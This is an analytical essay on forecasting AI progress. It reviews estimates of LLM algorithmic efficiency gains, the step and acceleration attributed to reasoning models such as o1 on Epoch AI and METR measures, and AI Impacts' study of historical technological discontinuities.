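Data may not dominate in large models as it did in the experiment. A small model has little capacity to waste on bad text, whereas a large one may do better with a bigger and messier collection. Forethought cites research in which the benefit of filtering shrinks as compute grows, until it is best not to filter at all. The recipes may have mattered mainly because they kept very large training runs from breaking down, a benefit that can't appear in small runs. No one knows whether the 12.0x would hold at a million times the compute.

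Still, the finding fits other evidence. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* divides progress into five kinds:

- improvements to the core learning algorithm
- techniques that let models handle long passages
- engineering that gets more out of particular chips
- better data
- changes such as human feedback and reasoning that do not translate neatly into efficiency

Byrnes guesses that the first kind, excluding the Transformer and Chinchilla, has improved efficiency by less than 10x since 2018, or about 30% a year. He doubts that gains from the engineering can compound indefinitely, since a chip's utilization can't exceed 100%.

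Byrnes checks his accounting against nanochat, a small program for training a model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training that model costs about $73, while training GPT-2 in 2019 cost about $43,000, so the cost fell by a factor of roughly 600 in seven years. Byrnes suggests a breakdown into 6x from cheaper hardware, 8x from better data, 5x from learning algorithms and 2.5x from engineering. The last three multiply to 100x, or a little under 2x a year. Although the total drop is real, the breakdown is his guess, and he says that he has never trained an LLM and that he wrote the post very quickly.

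People inside the labs have given higher figures. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, guessed in 2025 that efficiency was improving by about 4x a year. Byrnes suspects some double counting. When a company buys more chips, they may sit idle more of the time, waiting for one another, until its engineers fix the problem. The engineers may call that fix an efficiency gain, but an outsider who already counts the new chips would count it only as added compute. Outsiders can't settle this because the labs keep their best methods secret, and some may be better than anything in the public experiments.

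### Catching up with yesterday's best models

Estimates are much higher when they measure how quickly others can match an existing model with less compute. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, tracks the least training compute any model had used so far to reach each of a series of scores on an index of ten benchmarks. For each score, it fits a line to show how fast that minimum fell between 2023 and 2025. The median rate of decline across scores was 16x a year, and a weighted average was almost 60x.

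The individual lines vary widely. One shows a fall of 2x a year and another about 30,000x, and several are based on only two models. A critic objected that the result depended largely on Grok 3 and Llama 3.1, which are thought to have used compute wastefully. When the author removed them, the average fell to 44x and the median stayed at 16x. His overall guess was 20x a year, with an 80% interval from 2x to 200x.

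Unlike pioneers, developers who follow them know the goal is reachable and can train a small model on the output of a large one, a technique called distillation. In an early case that Epoch AI describes, a distilled model kept 97% of its teacher's abilities and took about 3% of the compute used to train the teacher. The usual accounting leaves out the teacher's compute. Distillation therefore greatly reduces the compute needed to reproduce existing abilities, but developers don't learn from it how to build a model better than the teacher. Many newer models also think for longer before answering, which shifts some of the compute from training to use.

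*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds a similar split between the frontier and the models behind it. It attributes more than the entire 54-percentage-point rise on a knowledge benchmark between Meta's Llama 2 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to scaling, with other factors offsetting part of its effect. Better methods show up in much smaller models that perform about as well as larger ones did before. Methods shared across the industry and methods particular to one company contribute about equally to that reduction in size.

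| Estimate | Period | Gain per year | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | 2014–2023 | About 2.7x | Text prediction, fitted to published models |
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | 2012–2023 | About 2.1x | Text prediction against an LSTM, extrapolated to 2023 compute |
| Recipes and data trained in combination | 2019–2025 | About 1.6x | Easy benchmarks at 10^19 FLOP |
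| *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* | 2018–2026 | About 1.3x | Core learning algorithm only, without the Transformer and Chinchilla |
| MIRI | 2023–2025 | 16x to 60x | Matching an existing model with less compute |

The last row is relevant to how soon many other developers will have a new ability, but it is the wrong row for forecasting when that ability will first appear.

### Rare steps with a gradual payoff

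The evidence suggests that language-model design improved mainly through a few large steps. Two changes produced most of the reconstructed efficiency gain, while dozens of published refinements added little. The gain still arrived gradually because the Transformer's advantage grew as developers used more compute, so a single invention can look like ten years of steady innovation. The main exception is data, which seems to have improved through many modest steps. At small scale, better data seems to have contributed more than all the changes made to models after 2019.

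The two patterns lead to very different timelines if compute growth slows. In the earlier example, where compute growth drops from 5x a year to 1.5x, the wait was 7.6 years. That assumed efficiency would keep improving 3x a year regardless, which fits a world of many small, independent improvements. If all the efficiency growth came from scale-dependent gains instead, it would drop to about 1.3x a year, and the wait would be 14.3 years. If half the efficiency growth came from such gains, the wait would be 9.7 years.

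As a rough historical check, Forethought uses the paper's earlier figures to calculate that if developers had never trained with more than 10^18 FLOP, the efficiency gain from 2017 to 2025 would have been 155x instead of 21,400x. Efficiency would have doubled every 13 months instead of every seven, and nearly all of that gain would have come from the switch to the Transformer.

A slowdown in compute might do less damage than this implies. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that because researchers were scaling up, they may have found algorithms that work best at large scale. If compute were scarce for a long time, they might look for methods that get more out of small training runs, as academic labs already do to some extent. Nobody has tested how much such methods could improve efficiency. Data might also keep getting better, although much of the progress so far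 has come from choosing better pages from the same web, which can only work so many times.

If large steps are rare, a forecaster also has to estimate how much the next one would matter. Against a trend of 15x a year, a gain the size of the Transformer's 352x, arriving all at once, would bring the milestone forward by 2.2 years. That is a lot for one idea, though less than the disagreement between most forecasters. A similar discovery could bring a larger gain at today's compute than the Transformer did in 2017, because the advantage of a steeper scaling curve grows with compute. It could also look unimpressive in the small experiments where researchers first try it.

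Efficiency figures from the past decade cannot show how much time removing a limit would save, because the compute-equivalent gain then has no finite value.

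## Reasoning models as a test case: did a new method change the pace?

Reasoning models are the best test of whether a new method causes a one-time jump in AI progress or makes the whole trend steeper, because they have by far the best before-and-after measurements of any paradigm shift.

### What changed with o1

OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024 and the full o1 that December. OpenAI probably built o1 from GPT-4o, an ordinary LLM released earlier that year. GPT-4o could already write out intermediate steps before answering, which is called chain of thought, but OpenAI trained o1 much more heavily to reason this way.

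Developers typically fine-tune the LLM on examples of worked reasoning before reinforcement learning. They then let it try each problem many times and adjust its parameters to make the chains of steps that ended in a right answer more likely. The trained model can make good use of much longer chains than its predecessor could.

Reinforcement learning and longer thinking were attractive because pretraining had become hard to scale. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, from the news site Transformer, explains that each earlier GPT used roughly a hundred times the compute of the one before, and that GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP to continue the pattern. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, estimated that a run of that size would take at least 200,000 chips. He thought OpenAI had about 500,000 at the start of 2025, which it also needed for experiments and serving customers. OpenAI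 instead gave GPT-5 less pretraining than its predecessor and relied on reasoning. Progress might have slowed without reasoning models, so a comparison with the old trend could understate their contribution.

### The size of the step

In August 2025, Anson Ho, who led the study of algorithmic progress discussed earlier, and Arden Berg of Epoch AI estimated the compute-equivalent gain from reasoning. They fitted an S-shaped curve of benchmark score against pretraining compute for a family of ordinary LLMs, such as OpenAI's GPT series. They then used the curve to compare each reasoning model with the model it was built from.

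On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level multiple-choice science questions, o1 scored as well as GPT-4o would have with about 9x the training compute. Training o1 probably took less than 20% more compute than training GPT-4o. Across two mathematics benchmarks and some other pairs of models, the estimates ranged from about 1x to 100x, with a central value around 10x.

The range is wide partly because few model families have enough published data to fit a curve. Ho and Berg also had to guess which models belonged together. Their main comparison outside OpenAI assumes that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet is essentially Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training added. The method also ignores ordinary improvements in pretraining, and they thought this omission might make the gain look too small.

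Claude 3.7 Sonnet can run with extended thinking on or off, and comparing the two modes separates the effect of training from the effect of thinking time. With thinking off, the model already had about half the gain on a logarithmic scale. If the total gain is 10x, roughly 3x comes from training and another 3x from thinking longer.

The gain was broad, at least on benchmarks. Reasoning made essentially no difference on about 10% of those Ho and Berg examined, and it added more than five percentage points on most of the others. The exceptions included a test of creative writing and GeoBench, in which a model guesses where a photograph was taken. However, benchmarks mostly consist of closed questions with checkable answers, the kind this training should help with most.

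In the worked example from the first section, a one-off gain of 10x brought the milestone forward by about ten months. The full range of 1x to 100x would bring it forward by zero to 20 months. Even if the central estimate is right, this gain alone would hardly justify a large change in timelines.

### The cost of each answer

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, objected in October 2025 that most of the improvement came from the models thinking longer, which adds to the cost of every answer. Training, by contrast, is a one-time cost that a company can spread over all its customers.

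Ord plotted the same two Claude models' scores against the number of tokens they wrote. With token counts on a logarithmic scale, the reasoning model's scores rose in a nearly straight line, and the older model's score was only slightly below that line. He attributed the small gap to training and the rise along the line to longer output.

| Benchmark | Gain from training, at equal length | Gain from longer output | Share from longer output |
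|---|---|---|---|
| MATH Level 5 (competition problems) | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| Mock AIME (harder competition problems) | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

Ord's result differs from Ho and Berg's even split partly because Claude 3.7 Sonnet writes two to three times as much as its predecessor even with extended thinking off. Ho and Berg counted the effect of that extra writing as training, while Ord counted it as length. It's not obvious who is right, since the longer chains, up to 30 times as long on MATH Level 5, are useful only because training taught the model to use them.

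Ord's point about cost holds however one divides the credit. If each equal gain in score requires ten times as many tokens, two such gains raise the cost of an answer from ten cents to ten dollars, and eventually the user would do better to hire a person. Longer thinking is therefore more like a one-off gain, limited by what people will pay, than a trend that can continue for decades. Cheaper computing would raise that limit. Cost also matters less for forecasting when AI can first do something than for forecasting when it will do it widely, since a company might pay a hundred dollars for one important answer.

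### A steeper trend

A lasting change of pace would matter much more than the 10x step. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* looked for such a change in the record scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index between December 2021 and December 2025. In the best fit, the record rose by 8.3 points a year until April 2024 and by 15.5 points a year afterwards. The ratio of the two rates is 1.85, with a 90% interval from 1.3 to 3.1.

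That analysis compared a straight line with a line that bends once, and a smoothly accelerating curve might have fitted as well as either. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, by the researchers who developed the index, acknowledged that real accelerations may be more continuous than a single break. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) therefore tested eight trend shapes, judging each by how well it predicted scores it had not been fitted to. It used four measures: the index, METR's time horizon, a combination of mathematics tests, and a coding benchmark called WeirdML.

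Three of the four measures had clearly accelerated. For those three together, the best predictor was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The reasoning line started higher and rose two to three times as fast, so the data contain both a jump and a faster rate of improvement. Several other accelerating curves predicted individual measures nearly as well. WeirdML showed no acceleration, but it had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, too little to detect a break reliably.

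METR's series also looks faster in recent years, though the amount depends heavily on the starting date. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), published that January, moved the measure to a larger set of tasks and gave these doubling times for models released up to late 2025:

| Models included | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Growth per year, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6x |
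| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9x |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17x |

The rows cover overlapping periods, so they are not three successive speeds. The figure for the whole period also relies on old measurements of pre-2023 models, which METR did not retest. A fair part of the apparent speed comes from the choice of tasks. On the new task set, the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57% while GPT-5's rose by 55%, which made the line between them steeper although the models had not changed.

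METR published these figures before it found an error in its curve fitting. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), the 3 March correction cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and affected earlier ones less. A 20% cut is about a third of a doubling. The models since 2024 cover about seven doublings, so the correction would lengthen the 89-day figure by only four or five days.

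The small number of long tasks creates more uncertainty. Only 31 of the 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of those. When METR left out the publicly available tasks, the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 dropped from almost 12 hours to just over seven, a difference of about two months of progress at the fast rate. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those tasks, and METR suspects instead that the model is good at the optimization problems among them. *You're gonna need a bigger boat*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, argues that the measure can show a trend over several years but not over shorter periods. That seems right, and it makes the 89-day figure the least trustworthy of the three.

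### A break five months before o1

The timing of the speedup fits poorly with the idea that reasoning models caused it. The best-fitting break in Epoch AI's index falls on 8 April 2024, five months before o1-preview. The 90% interval runs from March 2023 to 19 August 2024, which also ends before the release. METR's series breaks in October 2024, a month after o1-preview, but the acceleration is only 40%.

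The way the line was fitted may partly explain why the bend appears in the spring rather than in September, when o1-preview was released. Epoch AI required the line's two segments to meet at the break, so the line could not jump. If scores did jump in September, the line would have had to steepen earlier to reach the higher scores in time. A later analysis by Epoch AI fitted separate lines to reasoning and non-reasoning models. On the day of o1-preview's release, the reasoning line was at 137.3 points and the non-reasoning line at about 132.6. Extended backwards, the two lines cross in February 2024.

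The 4.7-point gap gives a second estimate of the step's size. Non-reasoning models were gaining a little over six points a year, so the gap equals about nine months of progress at that rate. This is close to the ten months saved by a 10x gain in the worked example.

The scores behind those lines also suggest that something else had changed before o1. The record among non-reasoning models rose by only 1.4 points in the 13 months from GPT-4 to the April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo, then by 10 points in under 11 months, to GPT-4.5 in February 2025. The later rate is about 11 points a year, close to the 14 that Epoch AI found for reasoning models. Measurement error could account for some of this acceleration, because GPT-4's score has a 90% interval from 121 to 130. Still, reasoning training probably explains more of the jump than of the change in slope.

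### Other explanations for the speed-up

Within a few months, developers began using more reinforcement learning, letting models reason for longer, and applying both methods to mathematics and programming. The most important question for a forecaster is whether the resulting growth can continue.

One reason to doubt it is that developers initially used very little compute for reinforcement learning. Suppose a developer starts with 1% as much compute for it as for pretraining. Increasing that tenfold raises total training compute by about 9%, and another tenfold increase nearly doubles the total. A third would multiply the total by more than five. After that, reinforcement learning compute can grow only about as fast as the developer's total compute supply. In 2025, Transformer quoted Epoch AI researchers as saying that its growth rate probably could not last "much more than a year".

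*METR time horizons*, a LessWrong post from early 2026, predicts a return to the old pace in 2026 or 2027 for this reason. But if horizons doubled every three and a half months instead of every seven for two years, they would end up about ten times longer than on the old trend. They would then stay two years ahead of that trend even after the old pace returned.

In the worked example, the milestone was six orders of magnitude away and the wait was 5.1 years. If progress ran 1.85 times as fast from then on, the wait would be 2.8 years. If the faster pace lasted only two years, the wait would be 3.4 years, which is not much longer. With a gap of twelve orders of magnitude, the wait would be 5.5 years if the faster pace lasted and 8.5 years if it ended after two. Someone who thinks AGI is close therefore has less reason to care whether the speed-up lasts.

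A commenter on the post thinks the burst may already have ended. In his reading, METR's 80% horizons stayed nearly flat after GPT-4, rose quickly as developers scaled up reinforcement learning, and returned to the earlier slope after OpenAI's o3 in April 2025. This is weak evidence because METR's method probably understates recent models' 80% horizons. METR found that fitting other reasonable curves raised these estimates by up to 100%.

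The speed-up may also be narrower than the headline figures suggest. The three measures that accelerated consist largely of mathematics and programming tasks, where a program can check the answer and reward the model. WeirdML is also a coding test, but it gives a model five attempts and no outside tools, conditions developers had not focused on in training. If developers shifted effort towards checkable tasks, an index made mostly of such tasks would rise faster even if the pace of progress elsewhere stayed the same. A forecaster interested in AI research itself, much of which is programming, could accept the faster pace with little adjustment. For AGI in the broad sense, it seems sensible to assume a somewhat smaller speed-up.

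Developers can also train toward a benchmark without meaning to. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the leading models' horizons in 2025 were between one and four hours, and that METR then had only 14 tasks in that range, all on publicly known topics. Ordinary training on similar problems could have lengthened the measured horizons considerably.

The speedup in Epoch AI's index could also partly reflect how its scale was built. *General capability*, an essay on measuring AI progress, compares the index to IQ. The researchers' statistical model determines how much ability one point represents, so a rise from 130 to 140 need not equal a rise from 150 to 160. METR's series avoids this problem because it measures tasks in hours of human work, and it also sped up, so the scale is unlikely to explain the whole speedup.

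Better training data might explain why non-reasoning models also improved faster after April 2024, but only if data started improving faster around that time. The experiments described in the previous section cannot show whether it did, because they measured the total gain between 2019 and 2025.

### The pace in 2026

The predicted slowdown had not appeared in Epoch AI's index by the middle of 2026. With data up to 1 September, Epoch AI still described progress since o1 as linear, at 14 points a year. The top score rose from 136.6 with o1-mini in September 2024 to 150.3 with GPT-5 Pro in October 2025, or about 13 points a year. It then rose to 162.5 with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, or about 18 points a year.

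No model beat Fable 5 in the following twelve weeks, and counting that time brings the later rate down to about 13.5 points a year. A pause that long is not unusual, since an even longer one followed the full o1. Individual scores are also uncertain by about three points either way, so neither the faster gains in spring nor the lack of a new record in summer is good evidence that the pace changed again. The later rate is still well above the 8 points a year from before April 2024.

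METR's series can't settle the matter. In May 2026, when METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it also began warning that the existing tasks couldn't reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. The test became unreliable for the leading models just when it was most useful to know whether the pace was holding. Naam's figures for real work at OpenAI, mentioned earlier, suggest slower growth from June to October, but they cover only one company and a few months.

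In November, by contrast, METR found that progress at Anthropic had sped up, and credited this mostly to AI's help with research. If METR is right, that help could have replaced gains from reinforcement learning without changing the trend, so the steady 14 points a year would not prove that those gains were continuing. Part of the change may also be invisible outside the company. According to Globaia's summary of METR's assessment, METR's estimate was higher than Anthropic's mainly because it included newer, unreleased models.

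## How often past technologies jumped ahead of their trends

On the Epoch Capabilities Index, the step to reasoning models equalled about nine months of progress at the earlier rate. Some older technologies have jumped ahead by centuries of progress. AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI might develop, spent several years looking for discontinuities in 38 technological trends, including the height of buildings, the speed of crossing the Atlantic and the power of explosives. It wanted to know how often technologies jump, as a baseline for judging how likely AI is to do so. *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated until 2020) collects the findings.

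### Turning a jump into years

The size of a discontinuity is the number of years by which the new record came early. The researchers set out their calculation in AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*:

size in years = (new record − last record) ÷ earlier progress per year − years since the last record

Suppose the last record was 600 units, set five years ago, and the trend was rising by two units a year. A new record of 800 adds 200 units, or 100 years of progress at the old rate. Only five years have passed, so the discontinuity is 95 years. For an exponential trend, the same calculation works with doublings instead of units.

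Explosives give one of the most extreme results among the group's ten clearest cases. An explosive's "relative effectiveness" is the number of kilograms of TNT needed to do the same job as one kilogram of it. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Katja Grace, 2020) reports that this figure rose from around 0.5 to 2 over about a thousand years, and that the first nuclear weapons reached about 4,500 in 1945. The earlier rise amounts to one doubling every 500 years. At that pace, going from 2 to 4,500, which is just over eleven doublings, would have taken about 5,600 years.

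With more exact data, AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* puts the jump at about 7,000 years. This figure depends far more on the choice of trend than on rounding, so the exact size of such a large jump means little. If explosives had improved linearly, by 1.5 units per thousand years, the same bomb would have been three million years early.

This unit is convenient for a timeline, though, because it also shows how much time a one-off gain saves. The tenfold gain in the first section's example was a ten-month discontinuity.

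AI Impacts recorded only jumps of at least ten years. It called those under a hundred years moderate and the rest large. It labelled a jump "robust" if a researcher judged that the new record clearly departed from an established trend. That judgment is subjective, but the investigation would be hard to take seriously without it. For example, Columbus's second voyage counts as a 1,465-year discontinuity in the speed of crossing the Atlantic because it was much faster than his first. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic passenger travel* (2019) suggests that this could be because crossing times vary, his crew had gained experience, and the second voyage, unlike the first, was meant to reach the Americas.

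### Ten jumps of more than a century

Ten events each produced a large and robust jump. The dates below follow the list in Grace (2020), except for the missile's, which is the date of its first successful test.

| Event | What jumped | Size in years |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | Over 1,000 |
| SS *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of ships | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
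| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | The same | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached by a man-made object | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | Over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power by weight | About 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | About 500 |
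| The superconductor YBa2Cu3O7, 1987 | Warmest superconducting temperature | 140 |

Grace's post and the main page seem to give different totals, mostly because she counts events while the page also counts the jumps they caused. She counts ten events with large robust jumps, five with moderate robust ones, and 48 whose jumps were not robust, for a total of 63. The main page has the same 63 events but 88 jumps, since one event can break records in several trends. The Pyramid of Djoser accounts for three of the large robust jumps, the *Great Eastern* and the transatlantic flight for two each, and the other seven events for one each. That makes 14, which matches the page. The post begins with 37 trends and ends with 38, and its count of jumps in the size of Royal Navy ships differs slightly from the page's, but neither discrepancy affects the count of ten events with large robust jumps.

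Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32%, had at least one large robust jump, and 53% had a jump of some kind. On average, a trend had a 0.1% chance per year of a large robust jump. About 1.4% of new records were large robust jumps, and these accounted for 14% of all progress and 38% of the progress in the twelve trends that had them. Most progress therefore came from other advances, even though the trends were chosen for their jumps.

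Grace warns that much of the data is unreliable and that the method involves many judgments. She would still be surprised if further work added or removed more than three of the ten events.

### Why these trends jumped

Several of the jumps happened when a technology that had been improving without affecting the record crossed a threshold. Aeroplanes are the clearest example. In 1903 the Wright brothers' first machine could reach about 30 mph, roughly the average speed of the fastest ocean liner in 1909. If it could have crossed the Atlantic, it would have been about six years ahead of the ships, too small a jump for AI Impacts to record. But a non-stop crossing needed a range of some 1,600 miles. When a plane first managed that in 1919, after sixteen years of gradual improvement in aircraft, it averaged around four times the speed of the best liner.

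Missiles had even less chance of arriving gradually. A ballistic missile is unpowered for most of its flight, so its range depends on the speed it reaches before its engines shut off. Grace calculates that a missile needs about 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic. According to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in long-range military payload delivery*, a missile slow enough to avoid a hundred-year discontinuity would have travelled no more than 300 km. Grace points out that someone who followed rockets and aircraft separately could have predicted the jump, because rocket speeds were rising faster and physics determined the speed rockets needed for long-range delivery.

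The telegraph also worked on land before anyone laid a cable under the ocean. The ocean cable was a huge jump in speed over ships only for short messages. The first one took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship would have been quicker for anything longer than about 1,400 words.

New physics explains two other cases. Grace (2015) notes in *What's up with nuclear weapons?* that matter typically stores about a hundred thousand times more nuclear energy than chemical energy by weight, and that a range of three orders of magnitude between the two is empty. Gradual improvements could not have carried explosives across that range. The Manhattan Project, which built the bomb, also cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars, presumably far more than anyone had spent on explosives research before. By the time scientists understood that such a weapon was possible, it was already worth a huge effort to build.

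Progress in superconductors seems to have jumped in the 1980s because a limit was removed. A superconductor carries electricity with no resistance, but only below a certain temperature. According to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature*, physicists had raised the record from about 4 kelvin in 1911 to less than 30 by 1986, and the leading theory seemed to set a limit at around 30. Then researchers tried ceramics containing copper and oxygen. The first reached 35 kelvin, and a second reached 93 the next year.

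However, discoveries on that scale rarely lead to a jump. Based on a list of scientific breakthroughs, Grace guesses that the twentieth century had about 70 of similar importance, but only a couple of them are among her ten events.

Other jumps came less from a sudden advance in knowledge than from someone paying for something that nobody else wanted. The engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel built the *Great Eastern*, which weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. Its owners never filled its holds, and they sold it after years of losses. The German army's Paris Gun fired shells 42 km into the air, mainly to frighten Parisians, although it was inaccurate and its barrels wore out quickly. Grace suspects that such a gun had been feasible for some time but hadn't been worth building.

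The size of the ship's jump also depends on the shape of the earlier trend. Royal Navy ships, which AI Impacts used for comparison, had been growing faster than exponentially. If ships in general were on the same accelerating curve, the *Great Eastern* was 11 to 13 years early instead of about 400. When a trend is already accelerating, fitting a simpler curve to it can make the next step look like a break. This is a real risk for AI, where the trends in several measures have recently steepened.

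Neither the pyramid nor the bridge fits these explanations well. The George Washington Bridge did use a new theory that allowed a much thinner deck, and it crossed an unusually valuable stretch of water, but Grace says she isn't sure why it was so far ahead of the trend.

### Important inventions with no jump

Progress in the AI examples was smooth. Chess players and programs have Elo ratings, which rise and fall with their results. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* finds no jump of ten or more years' progress in the rating of the best program between 1984 and 2018. The largest jump, in 2008, was four years' progress, and it stands out only because the rest of the trend is so regular.

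Chess programs then went through something like a paradigm shift. Traditional engines search through enormous numbers of moves using rules that people have tuned, while newer ones learn by playing against themselves. On the website Techno-Science, Adrien (2024) reported that Leela Chess Zero, a neural-network engine, and Stockfish, a traditional one, were four rating points apart, and that the best rating was still rising in a straight line. Stockfish is no longer fully traditional, though, since it adopted part of the new approach in 2020, when it began using a small neural network to judge positions.

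AlexNet, the deep network that won the 2012 ImageNet contest, did not register as a jump either. According to AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition*, its error rate was less than ten years ahead of the earlier trend. This finding is weak because the earlier trend covered only two years. Still, deep learning passes all three tests for a paradigm shift, even though AlexNet's improvement was too small for AI Impacts to record as a jump.

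Penicillin shows that a valuable invention can fail to produce a jump in the measured trend. American deaths from syphilis fell steeply around the time it came into use, but the fastest drop came slightly before doctors could have used it widely. An earlier drug, nicknamed the "magic bullet", was already effective. Penicillin's main advantage may have been that it was far easier to tolerate, a difference nobody had quantified.

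Even nuclear weapons jumped ahead of their trend on only one of two measures. They greatly increased what one aircraft could destroy, but AI Impacts finds no clear sign that they were cheaper than conventional explosives at first. An early atomic bomb cost about $16,800 for each ton of TNT it could replace, in 2014 dollars and excluding development costs, while TNT cost around $10,500 a ton in 1920. The TNT figure leaves out the rest of a conventional bomb, so it understates the cost of conventional weapons.

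### Jumps and changes of speed

Grace found a sharp change in the rate of progress in 15 of the 38 trends. In 14 of those 15, at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. At most one of the 18 trends without a discontinuity had a sharp change. She concludes that a discontinuity makes further fast progress much more likely, but describes this as a quick observation that needs checking.

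The changes could be dramatic:

| Trend | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Superconducting temperature, from 1987 | 0.41 kelvin a year | 5.7 kelvin a year |
| Aircraft speed record, from 1956 | 16 mph a year | 129 mph a year |
| Land speed record, after the first jet cars | 1.8 mph a year | 164 mph a year |
| Books produced, after the printing press | Doubling every 104 years | Doubling every 43 years |

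The link is partly arithmetic, because a change of speed can look like a jump when records are infrequent. If a trend speeds up from one unit a year to ten and nobody sets a record for two years, AI Impacts would count the next record as an 18-year discontinuity. Land speed records were set so often that the overall trend has no ten-year jump, although its pace rose about ninetyfold.

The faster pace doesn't necessarily last. The 1993 superconducting temperature record of about 133 kelvin stood for more than 30 years without extreme pressure, according to Argonne National Laboratory's *Superconducting temperature record set at ordinary pressures*. Had the record kept rising by 5.7 kelvin a year, it would have reached room temperature by around 2021. Pyramids went from 62.5 to 146.5 metres tall in about a century, but then nobody built anything taller for nearly four thousand years. The *Great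 Eastern* remained the largest ship ever built for about forty years.

Grace's count is also of trends, while forecasters usually want to know about a particular jump. Many of the 88 jumps belong to trends that had several, and a trend was counted if just one of its jumps coincided with a change of pace. The history therefore supports giving somewhat more probability to faster progress after an AI breakthrough, but not assuming that the first few months of a new method will set the pace for the next decade.

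### Do these rates apply to AI?

Taken at face value, the investigation implies about a one-in-three chance that AI will make a large robust jump at some point, which is almost certainly too high as a general rate. AI Impacts collected around ninety suggestions of technologies that might have jumped, many from people answering a public request that offered a bounty, and then chose among them partly by how likely a jump seemed. It describes its rates as a loose upper bound. The researchers could also have missed jumps, because they examined only part of many trends' histories and some records were poor, but this surely had less effect than choosing technologies that seemed likely to have jumped.

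The kind of measure matters too. AI Impacts separated "features", which are useful but not the main point of a technology, from measures of how well the technology does its job. Counting jumps of every kind, robust or not, it found a wide difference:

| Kind of measure | Trends | Jumps per trend | Trends with any jump | Trends with a large jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product features, such as ship size | 16 | 4.6 | 81% | 69% |
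| Technical features, such as light intensity | 8 | 1.0 | 50% | 38% |
| Product performance, such as cotton cleaned per worker | 6 | 0.3 | 33% | 0% |
| All others | 8 | 0.6 | 13% | 13% |

Forecasts of AGI are about broad ability, which is closer to performance than to a feature. By this table, AI should be less prone to jumps than ships or buildings. But six performance trends is a small sample. Even if every trend had the overall 39% chance of a large jump, there would be about a one in twenty chance that none of the six had one.

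A plausible reason for the difference is that people who compete directly on a measure tend to take each small improvement as soon as it becomes available, which leaves little room for a sudden leap. Progress was incremental when shipping lines competed for the fastest Atlantic crossing. There were more jumps later, when planes held the record and hardly anyone tried to break it. AI Impacts treats this as weak evidence that neglected measures jump more often. Because AI companies watch the main benchmarks closely, this is another reason to expect smooth progress on them, though abilities that nobody tests could still change abruptly.

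Nuño Sempere, a forecaster, tried to avoid the selection problem by taking 50 technologies from Wikipedia's history of technology list. He read briefly about each and judged whether it had jumped. He thought 19 probably had, 13 might have and 18 probably hadn't. Twelve of the 50, or 24%, seemed to him to have made big jumps, including aviation, printing, radar, transistors and PCR (the standard method for copying DNA). He guessed that about a third of those twelve would pass AI Impacts' stricter tests, which would leave four, or 8% of the 50.

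His sample is better, but his measurements are looser. He relied on his own judgment and admitted that his interest in discontinuities might lead him to see too many. A commenter also objected that a case such as petroleum may be a jump in how much people used a product, which is likely whenever a better product replaces a worse one. The ability to heat a house or travel a long way might still have improved smoothly.

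A member of AI Impacts replied that the two projects measured different stages of the same selection process. Sempere had estimated how many technologies look promising enough to investigate, while the 32% was the share of promising trends that turned out to have a large robust jump. Of the eight technologies on both lists, Sempere had marked one only as a maybe. AI Impacts had found large robust jumps in three of the other seven. Applying that share to Sempere's 24% gives about 10%, close to his own figure. The AI Impacts member added that some of Sempere's categories were very broad. A field as broad as robotics has many trends that could produce a jump, so the rate for any single trend should be lower.

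According to the reply, AI is plausibly one of these broad fields, which makes some jump more likely but each jump less informative. A sudden improvement in diagnosing cancer, for example, would barely change a forecast of AGI. Sempere raised the estimate for AI to about 30%, partly because he thought GPT-3 might have been a discontinuity, but said he hadn't done this in a principled way. Others answered that GPT-3 had continued a known scaling law, at least in predicting text. Roughly 10% is therefore a reasonable starting point for a technology picked without regard to its jumps, and the basis for raising it to 30% for AI is less solid.

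A deeper problem with applying any of these rates to AI is that AI improves so quickly. In the first section's example, effective compute grows 15x a year, so a ten-year discontinuity would require a sudden gain of nearly 600 billion times. Even the Transformer's estimated 352x gain equals only 2.2 years of progress at that rate, which would have been too small for AI Impacts to record. In a technology that improved by 2% a year, the same gain would have been a discontinuity of almost 300 years and would easily have ranked among the ten.

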